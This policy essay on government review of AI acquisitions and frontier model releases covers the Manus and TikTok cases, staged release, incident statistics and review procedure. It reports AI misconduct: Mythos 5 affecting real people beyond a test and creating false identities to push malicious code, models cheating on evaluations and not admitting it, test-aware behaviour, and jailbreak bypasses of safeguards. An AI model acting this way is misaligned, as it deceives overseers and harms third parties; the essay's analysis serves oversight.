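Two recent reviews, of Manus and TikTok, show how governments enforce decisions about who may control AI technology. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, and the TikTok case concerned the app's recommendation algorithm. Neither case involved a sale of frontier weights.

Manus began in China but moved its headquarters and most of its operations to Singapore. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation in January, when Meta was already connecting Manus to its own systems. Liu (2026), in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*, relays a report that the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. On 27 April, China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to cancel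 the deal.

*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had ended its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente* adds that Meta shut Manus employees out of its internal systems and banned its own staff from using Manus for company projects. Someone briefed on the agency's thinking had doubted that it could undo a completed deal and thought the order was mainly a warning, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

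The separation also affected users. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that Manus planned to delete some users' data created since the acquisition, after giving them a chance to back it up. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that Manus formally became independent again on 1 September. That was about eight months after the announcement and four months after the order.

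A government can therefore reverse a completed AI deal, at least formally. It is much harder to establish whether Meta's engineers kept anything they learned in the meantime. A separate RAND report on AI secrets says that technical insights are harder to protect than weights because they can spread through conversations, documents and code. A buyer that had received weights would also have had months to copy them. It would be safer to finish the review before the deal closes, or at least to keep the two companies' systems separate until the review is finished.

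The Manus case is also a poor model for a fitness test because another buyer could not learn from the order what security or safeguards would be enough. China's main concern seems to have been losing technology to the United States, and Key4biz reports that the agency published no detailed reasons for its decision.

The American government worried about the influence of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell the US business or face a ban, although President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. Mint's *US allows federal employees to download TikTok on official devices* describes the joint venture that took over in January 2026, in which ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake. The venture is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keeping the algorithm on Oracle's US cloud servers.

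In July the Justice Department decided that federal employees could use TikTok on government devices again, and said ByteDance's remaining stake "makes no practical difference" to security. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the law banning the app from those devices was still in force, that ByteDance still owned a significant stake, and that users had never had to switch to a new app.

The department was right that a minority stake need not give its owner control of the technology. But a reviewer can't determine who controls the algorithm from the size of the stake and the location of the servers alone. The reviewer would also need to know who can change the code, who checks the retraining and whether the former owner still has access. Buyers of a frontier model should ask similar questions about the seller, which may have kept remote access or left hidden behaviour in the model.

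### The objection that fitness tests favour large firms

Security staff and protected data centres are expensive, and large companies already have them. A strict security test could therefore leave a few incumbents as the only eligible buyers, and they would pay less because they had fewer rivals. Incumbents may also help write the standards that keep newcomers out.

This is a serious objection to a test that favours size or reputation. A test based on evidence can be fairer, because a large firm with poor controls would fail it and a small firm with a secure site could pass. The reviewing body can also let a small company rent space in an approved data centre or use the model through an independent host. It should publish the requirements early enough for bidders to meet them, and match them to how dangerous the model is.

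These measures help less at the highest security level, SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 is far beyond what private firms can provide, because it requires physically isolated facilities at secure locations and government help against foreign spies. The market does not reward companies enough for spending on that scale, so the paper suggests that governments share the costs, guarantee purchases or provide common infrastructure.

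Shared infrastructure could open the market to smaller firms, but officials would then decide who gets to use it. Unless they published their criteria and gave reasons for refusing access, firms with good political connections could gain the advantage that large firms have now.

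## What a staged release must show before it widens

A reviewing body can check one buyer or fifty trusted partners before they receive a model, but it can't check everyone who opens an account after a general release. By then, it must rely on evidence about the model and its safeguards. Releasing the model in stages lets the developer collect some of that evidence while it can still reverse the release.

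### Four decisions

Access usually widens in four steps, and a developer can stop before any of them, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Step | Evidence a reviewer should want | Trigger for stopping | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by the developer's staff | Tests for sabotage, escape and deliberate underperformance, before staff connect the model to company systems | The model evades a restriction or hides what it did | Mostly. The developer can switch the model off but must look for code and data it has already changed |
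| Trusted partners | Capability tests with the safeguards off; checks on each partner; logs that an auditor can read | An outsider gains access, or a partner's account is the source of an attack | Access, yes. Partners keep what they have learned |
| General access through the developer's servers | Attacks on the safeguards by skilled outsiders; proof that the developer can detect misuse and close accounts | Someone finds a bypass that the developer cannot close within a set time | Access, yes, though many customers may depend on it by then |
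| Release of weights | Tests of a version with no filters and with its refusals trained away | Any trigger has to come before release | No |

Internal use is easy to overlook because nobody outside the company gets the model, but staff may give it access to code and safety research that no customer could reach. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists ways a model could do damage inside the company, such as planting hidden flaws in software or corrupting the training data for its successors.

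Some models are never released beyond internal use. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one that Anthropic considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. A review that began at public release would not cover that model. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval of frontier models, lists deployment without permission, including inside the company, as one of the main challenges for such a scheme.

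Before each step begins, the developer should write down what would trigger a stop and name the person who can order one. Once it has customers and revenue at the new stage, it will be tempted to explain incidents away. Approval could also lapse after a fixed period, so that the developer has to bring new evidence to continue and the reviewing body doesn't have to find grounds for withdrawing approval. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that decisions to release or block a model should have time limits and be as reversible as possible.

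### From Mythos Preview to Fable

An early precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019 in successively larger versions. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi recalls that OpenAI did not know what effect generating text on demand would have, and that the model turned out to be harmless. OpenAI put the weights online at each stage, so it could pause further releases but could not withdraw the versions already out.

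Anthropic kept the weights of its Mythos models and varied who could use the models and with what safeguards. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic therefore reviewed its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, the first time the company had held such a review. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the card, lists about a dozen quick assessments, including attempts to make the model steal its own weights. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

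In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them without human help. This skill could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. In April, Anthropic therefore gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. The company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and said it withheld the model for reasons outside the policy. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its policy might therefore not have objected to a general release. Anthropic also disclosed oversights, found late in its evaluation, that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much.

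By early June the partner programme, Project Glasswing, had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms with the same weights. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, and the public received Fable 5, which had extra safeguards.

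Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes Fable's cyber safeguards. A detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If it is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Other safeguards cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on rival frontier models. Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

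Anthropic measured the underlying danger by testing Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

| Cyber test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a known software flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Finds a flaw without guidance and gains some control over the program's memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Turns known Firefox crashes into a full working attack | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

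On the test in the first row, Mythos 5 looks slightly better than a model the public already had, but on the test in the last row it succeeds ten times as often. A reviewer should ask for tests that follow an attack through to the end, because these models differ most on those tests.

Anthropic then tested whether Fable's safeguards would detect such work. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but took an average of 27 turns to do so, so an attacker might have made useful progress before being blocked. Outside testers also attacked the safeguards, and Help Net Security reports that they found no universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

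Anthropic's case for widening access therefore rested mainly on the new safeguards. The company concluded that Fable gave the public no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, which was already available. This is a reasonable justification, since it is easier to compare a model with an existing product than to prove that it is safe. But the comparison is valid only while the safeguards work, and Sexton recounts that another company found the bypass that led to the June shutdown within three days of the launch.

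The same argument could not justify access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to develop biological or chemical weapons. For that version, safety depends much more on which partners Anthropic admits and how well they control access.

### What a clean record proves

Even if trusted partners use a model a million times without a serious incident, many serious incidents could still occur after its general release.

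Let *p* be the chance of a serious incident in one use, and assume uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses with no incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean uses | 95% upper bound on the rate | Incidents this allows in a billion uses |
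|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 per million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 0.001 per million | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But to rule out more than one expected incident in a billion uses, a reviewer would need three billion uses without an incident. If 200 partners each used the model 1,000 times a day, they would reach a million uses in five days and three billion in about 41 years, so counting incidents during a partner stage of practical length cannot establish a rate that low.

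The rule also applies to the search for jailbreaks. If testers find none in 1,000 hours, the rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled attackers working 40 hours a week would put in 4,000 hours in the first week and find about 12. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found some kind of bypass in every system it has tested. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker could still spend several hours on the search.

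A single incident raises the upper bound only from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so a trigger based on the overall rate would hardly react to the first serious incident. A better rule is to stop for certain kinds of event, such as a partner's account being used in a real attack, and resume when someone has explained the cause.

### Why the bound does not carry over

Even the 3/*n* bound is too optimistic for a general release, because it assumes that future users will resemble past ones. Trusted partners are chosen because they are unlikely to attack anyone. If they never attempted misuse, their record would have been just as clean without safeguards. Suppose that after general release one use in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts. A billion uses would then include 100,000 attempts, of which 1,000 would succeed. The safeguards might also become less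 effective over time, because an attacker who finds a reliable bypass can share it.

Counting uses also exaggerates the size of the sample. If the danger comes from a few malicious customers, the sample is the 200 partners, not their million uses. Finding no malicious customers among 200 gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the malicious share, which would allow 15,000 in a million new customers. Even that bound assumes the developer chose the 200 at random, but it vetted them.

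Glasswing partners used Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, rather than Fable, the public version. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how well Fable's safeguards withstand attack. The reviewer can learn from it what the underlying model does by accident and how much defenders gain from the model, but needs separate evidence from people who are trying to break Fable.

The task can change the rate too. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At a true rate of three per million, the chance of even one such run in 43 would have been about one in 8,000. Most customers will never set the model a task like this, so the 21% rate does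 not describe ordinary use, but a rate measured in ordinary use would not have predicted the results of this exercise either.

Monitoring may also miss incidents. If it catches only a fraction *d* of them, *n* uses with no detected incidents give an upper bound of 3/(*nd*) on the incident rate. When *d* is 10% and no incidents are detected in a million uses, the rate could still be as high as 30 per million, or 30,000 in a billion.

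Asking the model what it did is a poor way to raise *d*. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers or probing the test software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when AISI asked them about it. AISI learned of the July incident because security monitoring flagged a connection through Tor, an anonymity network. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts. A company that uses a model for routine work will probably watch it less closely than AISI does, and Anthropic rates its ability to monitor use by governments and other AI developers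 as only a weak protection.

A reviewing body can ask the developer to measure *d*. An auditor could plant 100 realistic misuse attempts in the partners' traffic without telling the monitoring team. If the team found 60, the bound for a million clean uses would be about five per million, assuming real attempts are no harder to spot than planted ones. Some harm also takes months to appear, since an attacker may save a software flaw for later, and it would not show up during a two-week stage like the one for GPT-5.6.

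The count of clean uses should start again when the developer changes the model substantially, because clean uses of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Mythos Preview's partners, for example, received a stronger version during the staged release. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that this version completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which the earlier version had never done.

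Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* warns that a model with harmful aims might avoid detection by acting only in ways nobody would notice for months. A clean record would then not be enough to show that the model was safe. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for its earlier models because they were poor at concealment and showed none of the warning signs it would expect, but that reassurance weakens as models improve.

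### Models that suspect a test

Partner use proves so little that reviewers depend heavily on deliberate tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than elsewhere. In December 2026 AISI reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, includes the same figure.

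In the worst case, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could make a pass almost worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would do serious harm if it could. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one that doesn't suspect it is being tested passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10% to about 2%. But if a dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it will pass about 97% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.7%.

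Real models may be much less calculating. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it may behave the same way in either case. The important question is how far suspicion changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is incomplete. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a judging model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for the company's three comparison models. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

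OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reasoned a lot about the tests themselves unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. If this holds generally, such tests remain useful for choosing between two models, even when the absolute failure rates they measure are wrong.

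Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence, and a developer should not be able to dismiss it because the model thought it was being tested. In the July incident, Mythos 5 created false identities and pressed a real developer to accept malicious code, apparently having concluded that the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as a sign of failed alignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

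A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some evidence more than other evidence. A model can hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, but it cannot fake a working attack on Firefox, so a high score on a dangerous task is reliable and a low score is less so. Tests of filters depend less on the model's behaviour, because the filters are a separate system.

The developer can also repeat a test while suppressing the internal signals that accompany a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and compare the results. Anthropic used this method among others on Mythos 5 and judged it unlikely that test awareness had significantly undermined its overall conclusions, though it expects the problem to grow. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company has also based test scenarios on real internal transcripts to make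 them more convincing, but acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it can detect.

Outside testers can help because they choose different scenarios. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by essentially all available measures, but AISI found that the model continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. AISI cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

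### What a safety case adds

Each kind of evidence has gaps, and a safety case explains how the evidence fits together, which a list of test scores does not. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that nuclear plant operators already have to produce safety cases, and suggests that AI developers could do so even before a large training run.

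Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* has much the same form. For a model to cause harm on its own initiative, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. The company argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to make such attempts and that monitoring and security would probably stop any it did make. It then applies both arguments to six dangers and concludes that the overall risk is very low but higher than for earlier models.

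The two arguments are stronger together only if they can fail separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model attempts something serious and a 1% chance that an attempt gets through. If these are independent, the combined risk is one in 10,000. But a model capable enough to conceal its aims in tests may also be capable enough to evade monitoring. If every model that made an attempt could also evade monitoring, the risk would be one in 100. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A reviewer should therefore ask what single failure would defeat both arguments.

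Anthropic's reasons for releasing Fable could form a safety case for the narrow claim that the release would add little to the public's ability to hack.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards notice serious hacking | They flagged 407 of 410 attempts | Attacks unlike the test, such as one divided among many accounts |
| A blocked user gets no more help than Opus 4.8 gives | Opus 4.8 takes over after a block | Useful help before the block |
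| Attackers cannot reliably get past the safeguards | More than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak | A bypass for even one dangerous task |
| Anthropic can close a new bypass quickly | Its response times in earlier cases | A bypass that spreads before Anthropic learns of it |

The last column lists the stopping triggers. If one of them occurs, the argument for general access loses part of its support, and the developer should narrow access until it can repair the argument. The layout also makes it harder to use a strong result on one claim to make up for missing evidence on another.

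*Certified Safe* describes a possible approval scheme based on the US government's certification of aircraft designs. The regulator would first authorise training. During training, it would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a document setting out how the developer may deploy it and what the developer must keep monitoring. Belfield adds that if the results were not good enough, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

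The aircraft analogy is more helpful for the procedure than for the evidence. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, and some of its users may try to make it fail. Engineers also know much more about why aircraft crash than anyone knows about how a new AI model might cause harm. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments for them among the hardest parts of the scheme. When no good experiment exists, the reviewing body can still approve a narrower step, such as access for a few partners whose use it can monitor.

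A safety case should cover only the step the developer wants to take. The case for Fable depends on protections that would not come with a copy of the weights. Before approving the release of the weights, a reviewing body would need a new argument based on what the model can do with every safeguard removed.

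## Integrity of the review process

A safety case is useful only if the reviewing body bases its decision on it. When the US government reviewed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, outsiders could not tell what it based its decisions on, because it published neither its criteria nor its reasons. Insolvency law mostly guards against dishonest sellers and buyers, for example by banning bidders from fixing the price among themselves, but when a government decides whether a model can be released, the reviewers need rules too.

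### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking skills. Its text in the Federal Register has these main parts:

- A classified benchmarking process measures models' cyber capabilities and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
- The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
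- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government work together to select the partners that get early access.

The order calls the arrangement voluntary and says it does not create mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a May draft had a 90-day window and an early version would have made the review mandatory.

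The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last and does not specify who can end it. The government held GPT-5.6 at that stage a few weeks later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered model and relies on existing budgets, and that the review may be too short to find some risks. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot sue under it if the agencies take longer than 30 days.

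### From the Fable shutdown to a secret framework

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
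| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable returns the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6, which OpenAI releases on 9 July |
| 3 August | The White House says the review framework is complete but does not publish it |
| 29 September | Six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord with the president |
| 3 December | The companies agree to dates for carrying out the accord |

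The June shutdown began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the Treasury Secretary, and officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that one narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing them.

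Commerce then sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a single company now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately. This one covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays a claim by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no technical findings to dispute it.

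Officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. They settled for a new filter and commitments from Anthropic. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to warn it sooner about bypasses. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

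The Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, a request that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The preview reached around 20 companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was cooperating to reach a broad release sooner, but that this process should not become the long-term default.

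The framework that was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements is secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August. People briefed on it told Axios that a covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might end the exemption for open-weight models.

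### Triggers a developer can read in advance

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposed five questions for judging the framework: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who chooses the early users, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. On the first question, she argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.

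Export controls show how a government could publish review criteria without revealing secrets. As De Mooy explains, the United States has for decades published thresholds such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company can measure its product against the threshold and know whether the rules apply, without knowing how the government would try to break the encryption.

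The analogy is weaker for AI because engineers choose the length of an encryption key, whereas they discover a model's hacking skill by testing it. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a developer can stay just under a threshold, or improve a model later with training that uses little computing. A published screen should therefore be broad enough to catch some harmless models, and classified tests can then separate them from the dangerous ones. The government could also name the abilities that concern it, such as completing an attack on a company network without human help, but keep the test tasks secret, because a developer who knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold.

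A second kind of trigger, for withdrawing a model that is already public, mattered more in June, and the executive order does not mention one. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn the bypass into an attack;
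- how easily someone else could find it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last, because the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The scale therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, or each side will emphasise the scores that support its case. The companies can help to write the scale, but a public body should decide what score justifies a shutdown, because the companies would lose money from any shutdown.

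### The clock and what happens when it runs out

A review limit of "up to 30 days" needs a clear start date. The count could start when the developer has delivered the model, its safeguards and every document on a published list. The agency should have a few days to say whether anything is missing, and the count should pause only while the agency is waiting for an answer from the developer. If the developer changes the model substantially during the review, the agency needs extra time to repeat the affected tests.

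If the agency has not decided by the deadline, De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Without this default, officials have little reason to finish, because an official who approves a dangerous model may face a public inquiry, but few people will notice if a useful model arrives two months late. Officials could also punish a company they dislike by doing nothing, which is hard to challenge because there is no decision to appeal. Delay also leaves the people who defend computer systems without the best tools.

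The argument for holding a model until its review is finished starts with the agency's limited capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for compulsory testing under which developers could release a model if the government's evaluator missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would then depend on the evaluator having enough staff to finish on time. If an agency has two teams and a full review takes a team 25 days, it can finish about 29 reviews a year. If developers submit 40 models a year, about 11 will be released under that proposal without a finished review. Allowing release by default also rewards developers for answering the agency's questions slowly, unless the agency pauses the deadline while it waits.

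But holding the models by default would not give the agency more reviewers. In the same example, it would add about 11 models a year to a waiting list, and the agency would soon have to choose which companies to serve first.

The better default for an unfinished review depends on whether anyone can reverse the release. In a hypothetical case, there is a 1% chance that the review has missed a serious flaw. Ten more days of review would reveal any such flaw but cost the developer and its users $50 million.

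| Release | Cost if the flaw exists | Expected harm | Cheaper choice | Chance of a flaw at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, which the developer can cut off | $1 billion | $10 million | Release | 5% |
| Downloadable weights | $20 billion | $200 million | Hold | 0.25% |

The direction of the result is more reliable than these invented numbers. If time runs out, the release of a model that stays on the developer's servers can reasonably go ahead, because the government can still act if the review later finds a problem. For an early release with many unknowns, the default could be to admit the next group of users rather than the whole public.

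Weights should stay where they are until someone makes a decision. To prevent an endless hold, a case that passes its deadline without a decision should move automatically to a more senior official, who has a second deadline. If that official also fails to decide, the developer should be able to appeal.

### A closed list of outcomes

De Mooy would limit the agency to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly complains that the government has no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

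The June episode supports them. A better filter eventually solved the problem, and a list like De Mooy's would have let officials order one by a fixed date, with tighter limits on cyber requests until then. Officials instead asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and, when it refused, used a power designed to control exports. That power restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with whether a filter works. It would have barred some Anthropic employees from the model, perhaps including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

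A closed list might leave the agency without a suitable response to a danger nobody foresaw. The fixed delay partly deals with this, because the agency can stop the release while it looks for another legal power or asks Congress for one. The agency still cannot invent a new penalty during a negotiation.

### Written reasons and a record

Anthropic received the June letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had given only verbal evidence of the bypass.

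The legal reasoning was also thin. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions it cited. One provision concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. The letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. It is also doubtful whether remote access to a model is an export, since the user receives answers, not the weights. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

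If Commerce had been required to give written reasons, it would have had to address these problems before acting and explain why Fable should go offline if other public models could do the same things. There may have been a good answer, for instance that Fable could have done much more with the same bypass. Commerce could have given Anthropic's cleared staff the technical details in a classified version and published a short summary of the danger and of what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction.

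The Decoder relays a report that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable. Two White House offices later negotiated the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Developers need one office whose written answer binds the others. That office should also record who asked for what, including approaches from outside, such as calls from one company's chief executive about another company's model.

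Parts of this record can be published later. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, as well as prompt notice of any restriction. These would show whether some companies routinely wait longer than others, which no single decision can show, without revealing anything about testing methods. However, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

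### Conflicts of interest and appeal

The Defense Department is in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The NSA is part of the department, so the official who decides whether Anthropic's models are covered works for the company's opponent in court. There is no public evidence that the dispute caused the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, which made the suspicion of a link harder to dismiss.

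A department in a dispute with a developer should not make decisions about that developer's models. An official from another department could make them instead. The department in the dispute may still have the best technical experts, so it could submit its findings to that official in writing.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. An investigation is not proof of influence, but Nvidia also develops AI models, so a stake in it could give an official an interest in how the government treats Nvidia's rivals. Officials should disclose such holdings before a review begins, and those who have them should not take part.

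Companies that report a fault should also declare their interests, but the agency should not ignore a report because the company has an interest. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had reasons not to exaggerate the problem. A direct competitor might have had reasons to exaggerate, but its report could still have been right. The agency's own testers should reproduce the fault before it restricts a model, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

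Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to be the only form of appeal. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued over the June order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A developer could first appeal to a small, security-cleared panel from a different agency, which would have perhaps ten days to decide, and go to court afterwards. An emergency restriction should stay in force while the panel considers the appeal.

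Developers will appeal against restrictions but not against careless approvals. An inspector general with access to the classified evidence could partly correct this imbalance by examining a sample of approved releases each year.

### The case for secrecy and speed

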